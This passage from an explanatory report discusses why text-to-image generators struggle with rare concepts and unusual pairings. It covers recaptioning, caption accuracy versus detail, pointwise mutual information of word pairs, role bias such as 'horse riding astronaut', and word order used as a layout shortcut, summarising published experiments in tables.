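The ratio does not detect the "working from home" problem. If hundreds of pictures showed a hacker cat and only one caption named it, the ratio would be in the hundreds, but a prompt using that phrase would probably still fail. A high ratio is a good sign only when enough captions use the prompt's words.

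### Recaptioning

Developers can't change the captions people write on the web, so they replace them in the training data. In recaptioning, a model writes a new description of each training image. The best-known early example is OpenAI's DALL-E 3 of 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues suspected that generators ignore words and confuse meanings because their training captions are noisy and inaccurate. According to *Paper Summary #12* (2024), an account of this work, such captions tend to omit things such as the sink in a kitchen or the stop sign by a road, as well as the position, number, colour and size of objects. OpenAI built its own captioning model to fill these gaps. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI first compared generators trained on human captions, short generated captions and detailed generated captions. It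 then trained DALL-E 3 almost entirely on generated captions.

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) proposes two reasons why recaptioning helps. Generated captions are closer than alt-text to the prompts people type, and they provide more information per picture.

Most text-to-image models now learn from generated captions, according to Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*. Some developers still keep part of the web text, because it may contain a name that no one could read off the picture. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a procedure for a collection of about 700 million images, in which a CLIP-based score for how well the original text fits the image decides what happens to it:

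- Above 0.65, the original caption stays in use.
- From 0.30 to 0.65, a model writes a better caption from the picture and the original text together.
- Below 0.30, a model writes a new caption from the picture, with at most some background on where it came from.

The caption "working from home" would probably get a low or middling score for a photograph of a cat at a laptop, and the new caption might read "a tabby cat sits at an open laptop with its paws on the keyboard". Training on the photograph would then help the model with any prompt that describes such a scene.

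The style of the new captions also matters. Zeng and colleagues trained the same model on 13.7 million images with different mixtures of short and long captions. They scored each version from 0 to 1 on GenEval, which uses short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. They then had a language model expand the prompts into paragraphs.

| Share of long captions in training | Score with the short prompts | Score with the expanded prompts |
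|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Training on long captions produced both the best model and the one that did worst on short prompts. Repeating each short prompt 12 times, which adds no information, raised the second model's score from 0.17 to 0.49. That model had evidently learned many of the concepts, but the short prompts failed to elicit them. A two-word prompt such as "hacker cat" may fail for the same reason, regardless of what the training images show. Many developers avoid the problem by rewriting prompts, as Zeng and colleagues do. *Z-Image* (2025) varies the training captions, using long, medium and short descriptions, lists of tags, and imitations of the incomplete requests that users type.

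### Should a caption be accurate or complete?

A captioning model that mentions more also makes more mistakes. In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) tested whether precision or recall matters more for training. Precision is the share of a caption's statements that are true, and recall is how much of the picture the caption covers. They used 8,012 images for which people had described both the whole scene and separate regions. To raise recall, they added the descriptions of up to three regions, which increased the average number of nouns from 12 to 35. To lower precision, they replaced some sentences with versions that a language model had altered, though most of these versions were still largely true.

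They fine-tuned the generator PixArt-α on each mixture and measured how well it drew colours, shapes, textures and relations. The table gives the average scores (higher is better).

| Sentences left unaltered | Whole scene only | With three regions added |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than detail. Short, fully accurate captions did better than long ones in which every sentence was altered, and extra detail helped less as accuracy rose. But long captions with half their sentences altered did slightly better than the short, accurate ones (0.324 against 0.320). Detail can therefore make up for a fair number of errors, at least when each error is small.

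A second experiment used three models to caption 118,000 photographs. BLIP2's captions averaged 2.1 entities and were the most accurate, while uform's averaged 6.5 and were the least accurate. LLaVA's captions fell between the two in number of entities and were nearly as accurate as BLIP2's. However, the experiment used a LLaVA model to score accuracy, which may have biased the scores towards LLaVA's captions. Image generators trained on LLaVA's captions performed best overall, followed by those trained on BLIP2's and then uform's.

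### The captioning model's own habits

Captioning models learn from human text, so they have a reporting bias too. Kamath and colleagues examined the training data of LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4 had written much of it, under instructions to mention counts and relative positions. Words for counting appeared in 12.4 percent of the texts but correctly described the image in only about 6 percent of them. Many of the errors were invented details, such as a "left of" that should have been "right of". Negation and order in time, which the instructions didn't mention, remained rare. When the researchers made people write longer captions, people added more of what they usually mention, so asking for length alone does not fix the bias.

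This may be why DALL-E 3 still had familiar weaknesses after OpenAI had replaced nearly all its captions. Wu and colleagues gave it perfect scores for adding a colour or style to an object, but 0.75 for numbers and 0.61 for spatial relations. The captioning model may have neglected positions or got them wrong, or positions may be harder to draw than colours. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

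Recaptioning is especially likely to remove the names of rare concepts from the training data. A captioning model that can't recognize banku, a Ghanaian dish, will probably write "dumplings" or "dough", even when the caption it replaces said "banku". *Z-Image* and *Nucleus-Image* guard against this by giving the captioning model the information that came with the picture, so that it can name people, landmarks and events correctly.

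"Hacker" poses a different problem, because it is an interpretation of the scene. *Z-Image* uses long captions that are deliberately plain and restricted to observable facts. Such a caption would mention the cat, the hood and the code, but not the hacker. A developer who wanted the short phrase to work would have to either ask for captions that include interpretations, and accept more wrong guesses, or leave the interpretation to prompt rewriting.

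### Pictures that do not exist

Better captions cannot make up for pictures that a collection lacks. Zeng and colleagues found that the choice of captioning model greatly affected how well a generator followed prompts, but barely affected how well it drew long passages of text. That comparison used only images from ImageNet-22K, which contains few pictures with much writing in them. When the researchers trained a separate model on each of their 12 collections, every model scored low on drawing long text except the one trained on TextAtlas, a collection made for text rendering.

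Developers can fill such gaps with artificial images. This is fairly easy for text, since an ordinary program can print any sentence on any background and the caption is certain to be right. For a hacker cat, they would need an artist or another image generator that can already draw one. Training on generated images can also reduce variety. *MONET* (2026) trained six models on different mixtures of recaptioned photographs and images from a FLUX.2 generator. Adding generated images improved the match between text and picture, but with generated images alone, a measure of variety fell from 0.59 to 0.47. Much of the variety returned when a quarter of the training images were real.

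## Familiar concepts that rarely appear together

A model may have learned cats and hackers from thousands of pictures of each, yet have seen almost no pictures of a cat as a hacker. Whether such a pair is unusually rare depends on how often it would appear by chance. In a hypothetical collection of a billion captions, 5 million contain "cat" and 200,000 contain "hacker." If the two words were unrelated, "cat" would appear in 0.5 percent of the hacker captions, the same share as in all captions, and 1,000 captions would contain both. If a search finds only 10, the pair is a hundred times rarer than expected by chance.

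Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses this ratio as a logarithm:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ]

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of captions that contain *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both *a* and *b*. For "hacker" and "cat", PMI is ln(10/1,000) = ln(0.01), or about −4.6. A PMI of zero means two words co-occur as often as they would by chance, and a positive value means they co-occur more often.

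The co-occurrence count alone would be misleading. If 2,000 captions in the same collection contain "ocarina", 10 of them should also contain "cat" by chance. If 10 do, the PMI is zero, and the pair is rare only because ocarinas are rare.

PMI is undefined when no caption contains both words, because the ratio is then zero, which has no logarithm. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, therefore add one to the count of every pair, which would give "hacker" and "cat" a PMI of about −7 if they never appeared together. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) describes how PMI gives very rare words extremely high scores. In a billion captions, two words that each appear in ten captions, but together in only one, would have a PMI of about 16. Qu and Xie avoid this by leaving out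 words that occur 10,000 times or fewer. Another remedy is normalized PMI, which divides PMI by −ln *p*(*a*, *b*) so that it always lies between −1 and 1. The hacker cat's normalized PMI would be −0.25.

### When the parts are enough

A low PMI would do no harm if a model could work out what the combination looks like from its parts. Probability theory gives a condition under which it can. Let *x* be an image, *a* the label "cat" and *b* the label "hacker". By Bayes' rule,

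*p*(*x* | *a*, *b*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · *p*(*a*, *b* | *x*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Now assume that the labels are conditionally independent given the image. In other words, for someone who has seen the picture, learning that one label applies doesn't change the odds that the other does. Then *p*(*a*, *b* | *x*) equals *p*(*a* | *x*) · *p*(*b* | *x*). Bayes' rule also says that *p*(*a* | *x*) equals *p*(*x* | *a*) · *p*(*a*) / *p*(*x*), and likewise for *b*. Since *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the same for every image, they drop out, which leaves

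*p*(*x* | *a*, *b*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *a*) · *p*(*x* | *b*) / *p*(*x*)

A model can learn all three terms on the right without seeing the pair, and can use them to generate images. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so at each denoising step a program adds the noise predictions for the two prompts and subtracts the prediction made without a prompt. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) traces this method to work from 2022.

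The clearest case in which a model can combine concepts it learned separately is when each concept occupies its own part of the image. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) analyses images in which every condition controls a separate set of pixels. The network can then predict the noise in each set from those pixels and that one condition, so the training images don't have to show the conditions together.

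"Red car" doesn't quite fit this description, because the colour and the car occupy the same pixels. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions a more general version in which the parts need not be groups of pixels. One part could be the hue and another the pattern of light and dark. Repainting a car changes its hue but leaves most of its shape and shading unchanged. Even this version doesn't fit exactly, because the red has to cover the bodywork but not the tyres.

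"Hacker cat" is much further from the ideal, because a human hacker's hands, posture and clothes don't fit a cat's body. The term *p*(*x* | *b*) is high for images that resemble the training pictures of hackers, nearly all of which show people. It is close to zero for a cat typing in a hood, however well the image fits "cat". A hooded man with a cat on his lap scores higher overall, because the man looks like a typical hacker and the cat looks like a typical cat.

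The independence assumption is also less likely to hold during generation than for a finished picture, where it is normally clear whether the picture shows a cat and whether it shows a hacker. *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance* (2025) points out that conditions can depend on each other while the picture is still noisy. A dim upright shape at an early step could become a person or a cat. If nearly all hackers in the training data are people, the label "hacker" makes a person more likely and a cat less likely.

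Gaudi and colleagues found such learned dependence even in a very simple case, with models trained on handwritten digits in different colours. They measured how often an image had both the right digit and the right colour, requesting the pair either directly or by adding up separate predictions for digit and colour, as in the formula.

| Digit–colour pairs in training | Correct when requested directly | Correct when adding separate predictions |
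|---|---:|---:|
| All pairs, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All pairs, some more often than others | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Only some of the pairs | 33.14% | 7.40% |

Colour and digit are very easy to separate, but the models still learned whatever connection between them the training data contained. When every pair occurred at least sometimes, direct requests worked almost perfectly, even though some pairs were more common than others. An uncommon pair may therefore be much less of a problem than a missing one. Large text-to-image models also receive the whole prompt at once, so they aren't bound by the formula and may learn better ways of combining concepts.

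### What models draw instead

When a generator fails at an unusual pair of concepts, it may drop one, blend the two, or draw something that usually accompanies one of them.

In *DOS*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2025) measured the first two errors with prompts such as "a camel and a polar bear". Their 50 pairs combined things from different surroundings, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each thing was intact, mixed with the other or absent. With Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), both were intact in 46 percent of the images, at least one was mixed in 22.5 percent, and the remaining 31.5 percent were missing at least one. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figures were 78, 17.5 and 4.5 percent. The newer model rarely left things out, but it blended them nearly as often as SDXL did.

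*RADIANCE* attributes omissions to "prior dominance". The model was trained on so many images of ordinary dolphins that it produces one even when the prompt asks for a dolphin with thorns. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a related explanation in *Steer Away from Mode Collisions*. A mode is a region of high probability, meaning a kind of image that the model is likely to produce. A few training pictures of cats will have a dog barely visible in the background. Dutta and colleagues suspect that the model learns to treat such a picture as a good match for both "a cat" and "a cat and a dog". The modes of the two prompts then collide, and the prompt for both animals can produce a large cat with hardly any dog. They attribute this to instabilities in training and to the smaller number of training examples with several concepts.

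Their remedy is to divide the probability of an image under the full prompt by its probability under each single concept:

*p*(*x* | "a cat and a dog") / [ *p*(*x* | "a cat") · *p*(*x* | "a dog") ]

This lowers the score of pictures that would fit "a cat" alone just as well. Steering SDXL this way during the first fifth of the denoising steps improved the match between image and prompt. The improvement is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't show that a lack of training images caused the collisions, especially since cats and dogs are not a rare pair. Kang and Zwicker's method is similar but steers away from the prompt's common counterpart. For a snowy beach, it removes the part of the guidance that leads toward an ordinary beach.

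In the third error, the model adds something the prompt doesn't mention. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, asked Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and SDXL for "a tea cup of iced coke" and got the drink in a glass, an error they call latent concept misalignment. Iced coke usually appears in a glass, so the glass is a hidden third concept that replaces the tea cup. For "hacker cat", the hidden concept would be a person.

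To find more examples, the researchers collected 50 pairs by hand and sorted them into patterns, such as a drink in the wrong container or an animal in the wrong habitat. They then extended the list to 499 pairs with help from GPT-3.5. Image models had failed on all of these pairs when the prompt just named the two concepts. GPT-3.5 also wrote five fuller prompts for each pair, and image models produced four pictures per prompt. For 272 pairs, human graders judged all 20 pictures incorrect. They classed 173 of these pairs as latent concept misalignment and the rest as more familiar errors.

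These numbers don't measure how often rare pairs fail, because the researchers were looking for failures. The researchers also didn't count how often each pair occurs in the training data. They assumed the pairs were almost absent, which is plausible for coke in a tea cup but unconfirmed.

For the first part of the denoising process, Zhao and colleagues gave SDXL only the concept that it tended to lose, and after that they gave it the complete prompt. More than half of the 173 pairs then came out correctly at least some of the time, with no further training, so SDXL could already draw many of the pictures that the usual companion had displaced. In July 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 and new versions of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney still did poorly on the tea cup, although DALL-E 3 did better when GPT-4 elaborated the prompt.

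### Pair frequency and recognition

The most detailed evidence on pair frequency comes from models that recognise images. Qu and Xie computed PMI for pairs drawn from 21,718 words in the captions of LAION-400M. They chose 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet object class with another visible thing, and used the generator FLUX.1-dev to draw them, for example as a chicken pot pie on top of a chart. They then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet object.

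CLIP's accuracy rose with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word pair (correlation 0.97). It was 14 percentage points higher for the 5 percent of images with the highest PMI than for the 5 percent with the lowest. Because PMI corrects for how common each word is, the rarity of individual objects alone can't easily explain the difference. The gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models to 13.4 for the largest.

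Qu and Xie also edited real photographs by pasting in a picture of a second object, at most a tenth of the photograph's size, at a random position. CLIP's accuracy differed by 10 points between objects with a high and a low PMI (correlation 0.75). Fine-tuning CLIP on these edited photographs reduced the gap to one point but made almost no difference on the generated images, so the model had not learned to handle unusual pairs in general.

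The effect also appears in LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images and uses CLIP to process them. On two sets of questions, its accuracy was 15 points higher when the words in the question and answer had a high average PMI (correlations of 0.70 and 0.62). A version that uses OpenAI's own CLIP had gaps of 10 and 13 points, even though the PMI was calculated from LAION-400M and OpenAI's training data is private. This suggests that the same pairs are rare in both datasets.

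In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in a wider range of models. They computed normalized PMI for 80 kinds of object in the COCO photographs, where toasters often appear with microwaves, seldom with cars and never with giraffes. They then compared how well each model recognised objects in their most and least typical combinations. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for a specialised object detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP. A CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs had a smaller gap (9.5 points) than OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion, so more data of the same kind doesn't seem to solve the problem.

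Gairola and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to generate scenes combining objects that never appear together in COCO. To check whether flaws in the images could explain recognition errors, they asked people to list what they saw. People named the target object in 98.3 percent of the scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3 percent of those with unusual combinations. For a model based on DINOv3, the figure fell from 98 to 67 percent. A version of that model trained on photographs with random objects pasted into them reached 96 percent on the unusual combinations. This is good evidence that the mix of objects in the training data causes much of the deficit. The pasting helped less on real photographs, where it reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 4.1.

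*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* seems to contradict all this. Given a caption, CLIP found the right photograph about as often for new combinations of familiar objects as for combinations in its training data.

Differences in design may explain the disagreement. The combinations in that study come from ordinary photographs, so none is as odd as a pie on a chart. A photograph of three objects also counts as new even if each pair of them has appeared together before. When CLIP searches for a photograph, every object in the caption helps identify it, whereas the second object in Qu and Xie's test is a distraction. CLIP can probably handle a new but sensible combination fairly well and still misidentify an object when the things around it suggest something else.

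All of these studies measure recognition, which only requires naming what is already in the picture, whereas a generator has to work out how the two things fit together. The generators that produced the test images still did fairly well. Qu and Xie judged FLUX.1-dev's pictures realistic even for pairs with a low PMI, though they concede that generators may handle uncommon prompts poorly. In Gairola and colleagues' work, a detection program found 89.5 percent of the requested objects in the first picture that Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced. These prompts were full sentences, and most asked for objects next to each other, which is easier than drawing a cat in the role of a hacker.

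### Direct tests on image generators

In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open generators on 113 concept pairs from Zhao and colleagues' collection. For each pair, they used Gemini 3 Pro to create a counterpart whose concepts commonly appear together. They used Qwen3-VL to score the pictures from 0 to 1 according to whether both concepts were present and correctly related.

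| Generator | Common pairs | Rare pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Z-Image | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Show-o2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

All ten models scored 0.07 to 0.15 lower on the rare pairs. But scores of 0.80 to 0.90 are high for a collection that Zhao and colleagues built from pairs older models had failed to draw. The two studies graded differently, so the scores don't measure progress exactly, but newer models can evidently draw many of these pairs.

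The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the judge may have the same biases as the generators. Zhao and colleagues noticed that two automatic scorers gave lower scores to images that correctly showed iced coke in a tea cup than to images that showed it in a glass. Lei and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, didn't count how often the pairs appear in any training collection.

Byun and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for ten pairs of animals that share a habitat, such as giraffe and elephant, and ten that don't, such as camel and penguin. For each pair, they divided the number of captions with both animals by the number with at least one. The average was 0.992 percent for animals that share a habitat and 0.024 percent for the others, about 40 times lower. No caption contained both "koala" and "walrus".

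In a separate test with 20 pairs of each kind and ten images per pair, the share of correct images was at least 26.5 percentage points lower for animals from different habitats than for animals from the same habitat. Byun and colleagues conclude that the training data is partly to blame. This is the most direct evidence here linking how often pairs appear in captions to failed images, but it compares two groups of pairs and doesn't show that the rarest pairs within a group fail most. Also, most of the animals in the caption search weren't in the drawing test.

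A model can sometimes draw two concepts together even when its training data lacks that pair. In the piano and submarine experiment described earlier, the generator often drew both, although its fine-tuning data had no picture of them together.

### Other reasons why a rare pair may be hard

People rarely photograph things together that don't belong together, and such things can also be hard to fit into one picture. A camel and a penguin share no natural background, and a picture that shows a whole giraffe leaves little room for a toaster. The phrase "hacker cat" is also ambiguous, and a grader who expects a cat that hacks will fail a good picture of a hacker's cat. In such cases, low PMI would correlate with failure but not cause it.

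Models can also fail on common pairs. Byun and colleagues' prompts include "a fork and a spoon", which presumably appear together in many pictures. It is one of 50 pairs with similar textures, on which SDXL succeeded only 58 percent of the time. On pairs with similar shapes, such as a basketball and an orange, it succeeded 48 percent of the time, barely more than on pairs from different surroundings. *DiffusionPID* (2024) reports that models often fuse two members of one category, such as a cat and an elephant, or draw only one of them, and suggests that the model treats the two words as synonyms.

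The way the model encodes the prompt also causes some of the failures. Byun and colleagues changed only the text vectors, moving those for the two things further apart. This raised SDXL's success rate on pairs from different surroundings from 46 to 68.5 percent, so SDXL could already draw many of the pairs it had been getting wrong.

The objection is fairly weak for recognition, because people had little trouble with the strange scenes and training on random combinations removed most of the model's deficit. It remains serious for generators. The common pairs that Lei and colleagues used for comparison differ from the rare pairs in more than frequency, and Byun and colleagues deliberately chose animals from different habitats. Separating the effect of missing training pictures from the effect of these other differences would require training the same generator with and without pictures of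 a given pair.

Even a perfect count of how often two concepts appear together would not show how they relate. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the same for "hacker" and "cat" as for "cat" and "hacker". A collection with many images of astronauts riding horses would give "astronaut" and "horse" a high PMI, even if it had no images of a horse riding an astronaut.

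## Relations and roles: why "horse riding astronaut" is harder than the reverse

In "an astronaut riding a horse", the astronaut is the agent, who performs the action, and the horse is the patient, which undergoes it. These parts in a relation are called roles. Swapping them gives "a horse riding an astronaut", which uses the same words but requires a very different picture.

Training captions can describe a relation far more often in one direction than in the other. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2023) reports a search of Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data that found 1,444 captions about a woman walking a dog and 10 about a dog walking a woman. It also found 1,536 captions in which a woman carries a child and two in which a child carries a woman. Counting how often "woman" and "dog" appear together would not reveal this difference.

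### The astronaut and the horse

The best-known example dates from 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and then Google's Imagen produced convincing pictures of an astronaut riding a horse. In *Horse rides astronaut*, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed to four failed attempts by Imagen to depict a horse riding an astronaut. One researcher joked that Imagen might have had the wrong training set, another blamed the training set's annotations, and a third suggested that the model had enough common sense to reject the idea.

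Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, then showed that Imagen could draw the scene if the user worded the prompt in just the right way. Marcus argues that this disproves the other explanations, because if the model can produce the picture, the fault must lie in how it connects language to images. He adds that these systems have no step that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, so even a correct picture of an astronaut on a horse may come from something closer to keyword matching.

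Imagen was able to draw the scene when the prompt was reworded. The training data could still explain the original failure, though, because a model learns how language relates to images from captions. If "riding" nearly always appears with a person on top, a model can get almost every training picture right while ignoring which noun is the subject. Marcus also concedes that the analysis wasn't a proper experiment, since it relied on examples from Google's paper and the internet.

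### Counting who does what to whom

Lovering and Pavlick tested whether the training data could explain such failures. They automatically searched about 1.3 billion captions for subject-verb-object triads and found that about 10 percent of the captions contained one. They chose 769 triads of varying frequency that someone could in principle draw, in which the subject was always the agent and the object the patient. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated one image for each. Five people rated how well each image matched its prompt, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

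They then estimated how much the rating changes when a triad, or its reverse, becomes ten times as common, taking into account how often each word appears in each role elsewhere.

| Prompts | Effect of the triad's own frequency | Effect of the reverse's frequency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only this direction occurs in training | +0.31 | – |
| Only the reverse occurs in training | – | −0.06 (not significant) |
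| Both occur, and this direction is more common | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both occur, and this direction is rarer | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |

A triad's own frequency matters. Of the 26 first-row prompts with more than 100 captions, 18 succeeded, meaning their average rating was above 0.75.

The evidence about the reverse is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It says that the more often "astronaut riding horse" appears in training, the worse the model draws "horse riding astronaut". But that prompt belongs in the second or fourth row, where the effect isn't statistically significant. The large effect, −0.40, applies to prompts in the more common direction. For example, "a dog chasing a ball" would come out worse if captions about balls chasing dogs were also fairly common. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that they found no strong evidence for their original explanation of the horse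 and the astronaut, but suggest that low ratings for the rarer direction may have hidden the effect. When both directions occurred in training, however, the average rating was 0.46 for the rarer one and 0.50 for the more common one, so low ratings probably don't fully explain why the effect was missing.

For triads that never occurred in training, the agent's usual role was a better predictor. The rating fell by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in how often the agent appeared elsewhere as a patient, the thing being acted on. The model may therefore draw "a ball chasing a dog" badly mainly because balls are usually acted on.

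Rare and common triads also seemed to fail in different ways. In five of six failed images for very rare triads, either the agent or the patient was missing. In six failures for common triads, the agent was always present and the patient usually was, but the action was often more ordinary than the one requested. Some rare triads came out well, perhaps because the model had learned similar ones. For example, many pictures of dogs biting bones might help it draw a hound chewing a stick.

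These results come from one model and one image per prompt. The counts are also rough. The researchers checked 100 captions in which the program had found a triad, and 36 didn't contain one. In Lovering and Pavlick's web summary of the study, Lovering has since added that reinforcement learning methods, which give a model direct feedback on its images, have apparently helped. Lovering still expects the underlying problems to persist in a milder and less obvious form, and sees no systematic fix.

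### A mouse chasing a cat

Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Diffusion Models*, make a stronger case that the common direction of an action interferes with drawing the rare one. Their test, RoleBench, uses actions in an unusual direction, such as "mouse chasing cat". Leading generators consistently drew the common version, a cat chasing a mouse, a failure the researchers call role collapse. The models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, so they were able to show a mouse as the chaser.

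The models can draw a mouse chasing a boy, which suggests that the mouse's usual role isn't the whole problem. A likely reason they fail with a cat is that the training data contains many pictures of cats chasing mice. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because replacing the cat with a boy also changes who is being chased. Cats may seldom appear in training images as the ones running away, or a fleeing boy may be easier to draw.

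Malakouti and Kovashka's remedy, ReBind, uses such intermediate cases to teach the roles separately. In some, the mouse is still the agent but chases someone other than the cat, while in others the cat is still the patient but has a different pursuer. The model can then learn each animal's unfamiliar role from scenes that have no common reversed version for it to generate instead.

### Measuring how unevenly roles are filled

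Checking every possible triad in a large collection would be impractical. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, instead propose two measures of how a collection distributes concepts over roles. Completeness asks whether each concept ever appears in a given role:

completeness of a role = concepts that appear in the role ÷ all concepts

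The score for the whole collection is the average over the roles, weighted by how often each occurs. Balance describes how evenly a concept's appearances are spread over the roles:

balance of a concept = −Σ *p* · log *p* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of roles, *p* is the share of the concept's appearances in a given role, and the sum runs over all roles. Balance is 1 if the concept appears equally often in every role and 0 if it appears in only one. The collection's score is again an average, weighted by how often each concept appears.

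Suppose a collection has four images.

| Images | On top | Underneath |
|---:|---|---|
| 2 | Astronaut | Horse |
| 1 | Cat | Dog |
| 1 | Dog | Cat |

Three of the four concepts appear on top and three appear underneath, so completeness is 75 percent. The cat and the dog each have a balance of 1, while the astronaut and the horse each have a balance of 0. Each concept appears twice, so the collection's balance is 50 percent. Replacing one of the astronaut pictures with one of a horse on top of an astronaut would raise both scores to 100 percent.

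Chang and colleagues calculate the same scores for captions, where the roles are subject and object. In the original four-image collection, one caption might read "an astronaut is on top of a horse" and another "a horse is at the bottom of an astronaut". The astronaut and the horse are then each the subject once and the object once. If the captions for the cat and dog are equally varied, the full set of captions is perfectly complete and balanced, even though the astronaut is on top in both pictures.

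Real image collections are uneven for some relations but not others. Chang and colleagues found a visual balance of only 36 percent for above and below in Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, but 93 percent for left and right in a set based on another collection, Visual Genome. Gravity and habit largely determine whether a cup or a table is on top, but not which of two cups is on the left.

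### Training on balanced roles

Chang and colleagues tested whether this skew causes failures by training image generators on pairs of icons, one above the other, with captions such as "a book is on top of a cup". They used 30 to 90 icons and tested the models on arrangements missing from the training data.

When every icon appeared equally often in both positions, the models drew all the new arrangements correctly, even though the researchers had deliberately trained them on only a small share of the possible arrangements. When some icons appeared in only one position, accuracy on new arrangements never reached 100 percent, and with fewer icons it stayed below 50 percent. When every icon appeared in both positions but not equally often, accuracy fell mainly in sets with fewer icons. Skewed captions mostly slowed learning. Coverage predicted success poorly, since some models did worse than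 others despite having seen a much larger share of the possible arrangements.

The researchers then trained models on photographs of 15 household objects placed side by side. They selected each training set from the same 308 samples. The table gives the percentages for each selection and lists completeness separately for the two positions.

| Completeness | Balance | Coverage | Accuracy on new arrangements |
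|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 and 50 | 63 | 47 | 18.8 |
| 80 and 73 | 77 | 50 | 19.5 |
| 87 and 87 | 75 | 49 | 25.9 |
| 100 and 100 | 73 | 44 | 10.2 |
| 100 and 100 | 88 | 49 | 28.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 48 | 48.6 |

Among the three selections in which every object appeared in both positions, accuracy rose from 10 to 49 percent as balance increased. This gain came from choosing different photographs, not from adding more. But the least balanced of these selections did worse than all the incomplete ones, so completeness alone evidently isn't enough. In a parallel series with skewed captions, accuracy ranged from 57 to 67 percent, higher than for the fully balanced selection in the table, so something besides skew must have differed between the two series.

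Even the best model in the table failed on about half of the new arrangements. Chang and colleagues suspect that there were too few objects and that their exact position and posture varied too much. In a sample of the generated images, 42 percent showed the right objects in reversed order, and only 14 percent were correct.

Model design also matters. The researchers' first experiments failed until they gave the image network each patch's explicit position in the picture, which most open-source implementations left out. They also trained small classifiers to predict from a noun's text vector whether the object belonged on top or underneath. Accuracy never rose much above 75 percent with vectors from CLIP's text encoder, but it exceeded 99 percent, even for unfamiliar nouns, with vectors from a large version of another encoder, T5.

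A weak text encoder may be less of a problem in newer generators, where the image network itself determines much of how the words relate. But Spingarn and colleagues found that the network needs each word's position in the prompt as well as the word. Without the positions, "a horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse" would give the network the same input.

### Word order as a shortcut

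A network that uses word order can still use it wrongly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, examined captions that name two things shown side by side. The thing named first was on the left in 89 percent of cases in a sample from the web collection LAION, and in 87 percent in a sample from another, DataComp. A model trained on such data can learn to treat word order as an instruction about layout.

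Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts for scenes that have a fixed layout. On a clock face, for example, the 9 is on the left and the 3 is on the right, whichever number the prompt mentions first. They also tested roles by having models edit pictures. Given a picture with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, the model might have to make the dog sleep and the cat jump. The table gives the percentage of correct images when the prompt mentioned things from left to right and when it mentioned them from right to left.

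| Model | Layout, order matches | Layout, order reversed | Roles, order matches | Roles, order reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nano Banana | 93.2 | 17.6 | 96.3 | 91.9 |
| GPT-Image | 79.5 | 15.3 | 94.4 | 79.6 |
| Midjourney v7 | 90.2 | 21.7 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.8 | 28.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| FLUX-dev | 79.8 | 24.7 | 84.3 | 76.8 |
| SDXL | 83.3 | 23.6 | 73.5 | 62.2 |

Reversing the words ruined the layout in every model but damaged the roles much less. The editing test is easier in one respect because the model starts from a picture that already contains both animals.

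Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image on 2,000 image-caption pairs in which each picture appeared in both its original and mirrored form, with the same caption. When a prompt didn't specify a layout, the share of images in which FLUX-dev put the first-named object on the same side fell from about 94 percent to 74 percent. Its accuracy on layouts with reversed word order doubled to 49 percent. This is good evidence that unbalanced data causes much of the bias. But for roles with reversed word order, accuracy rose only from 76.8 to 79.5 percent.

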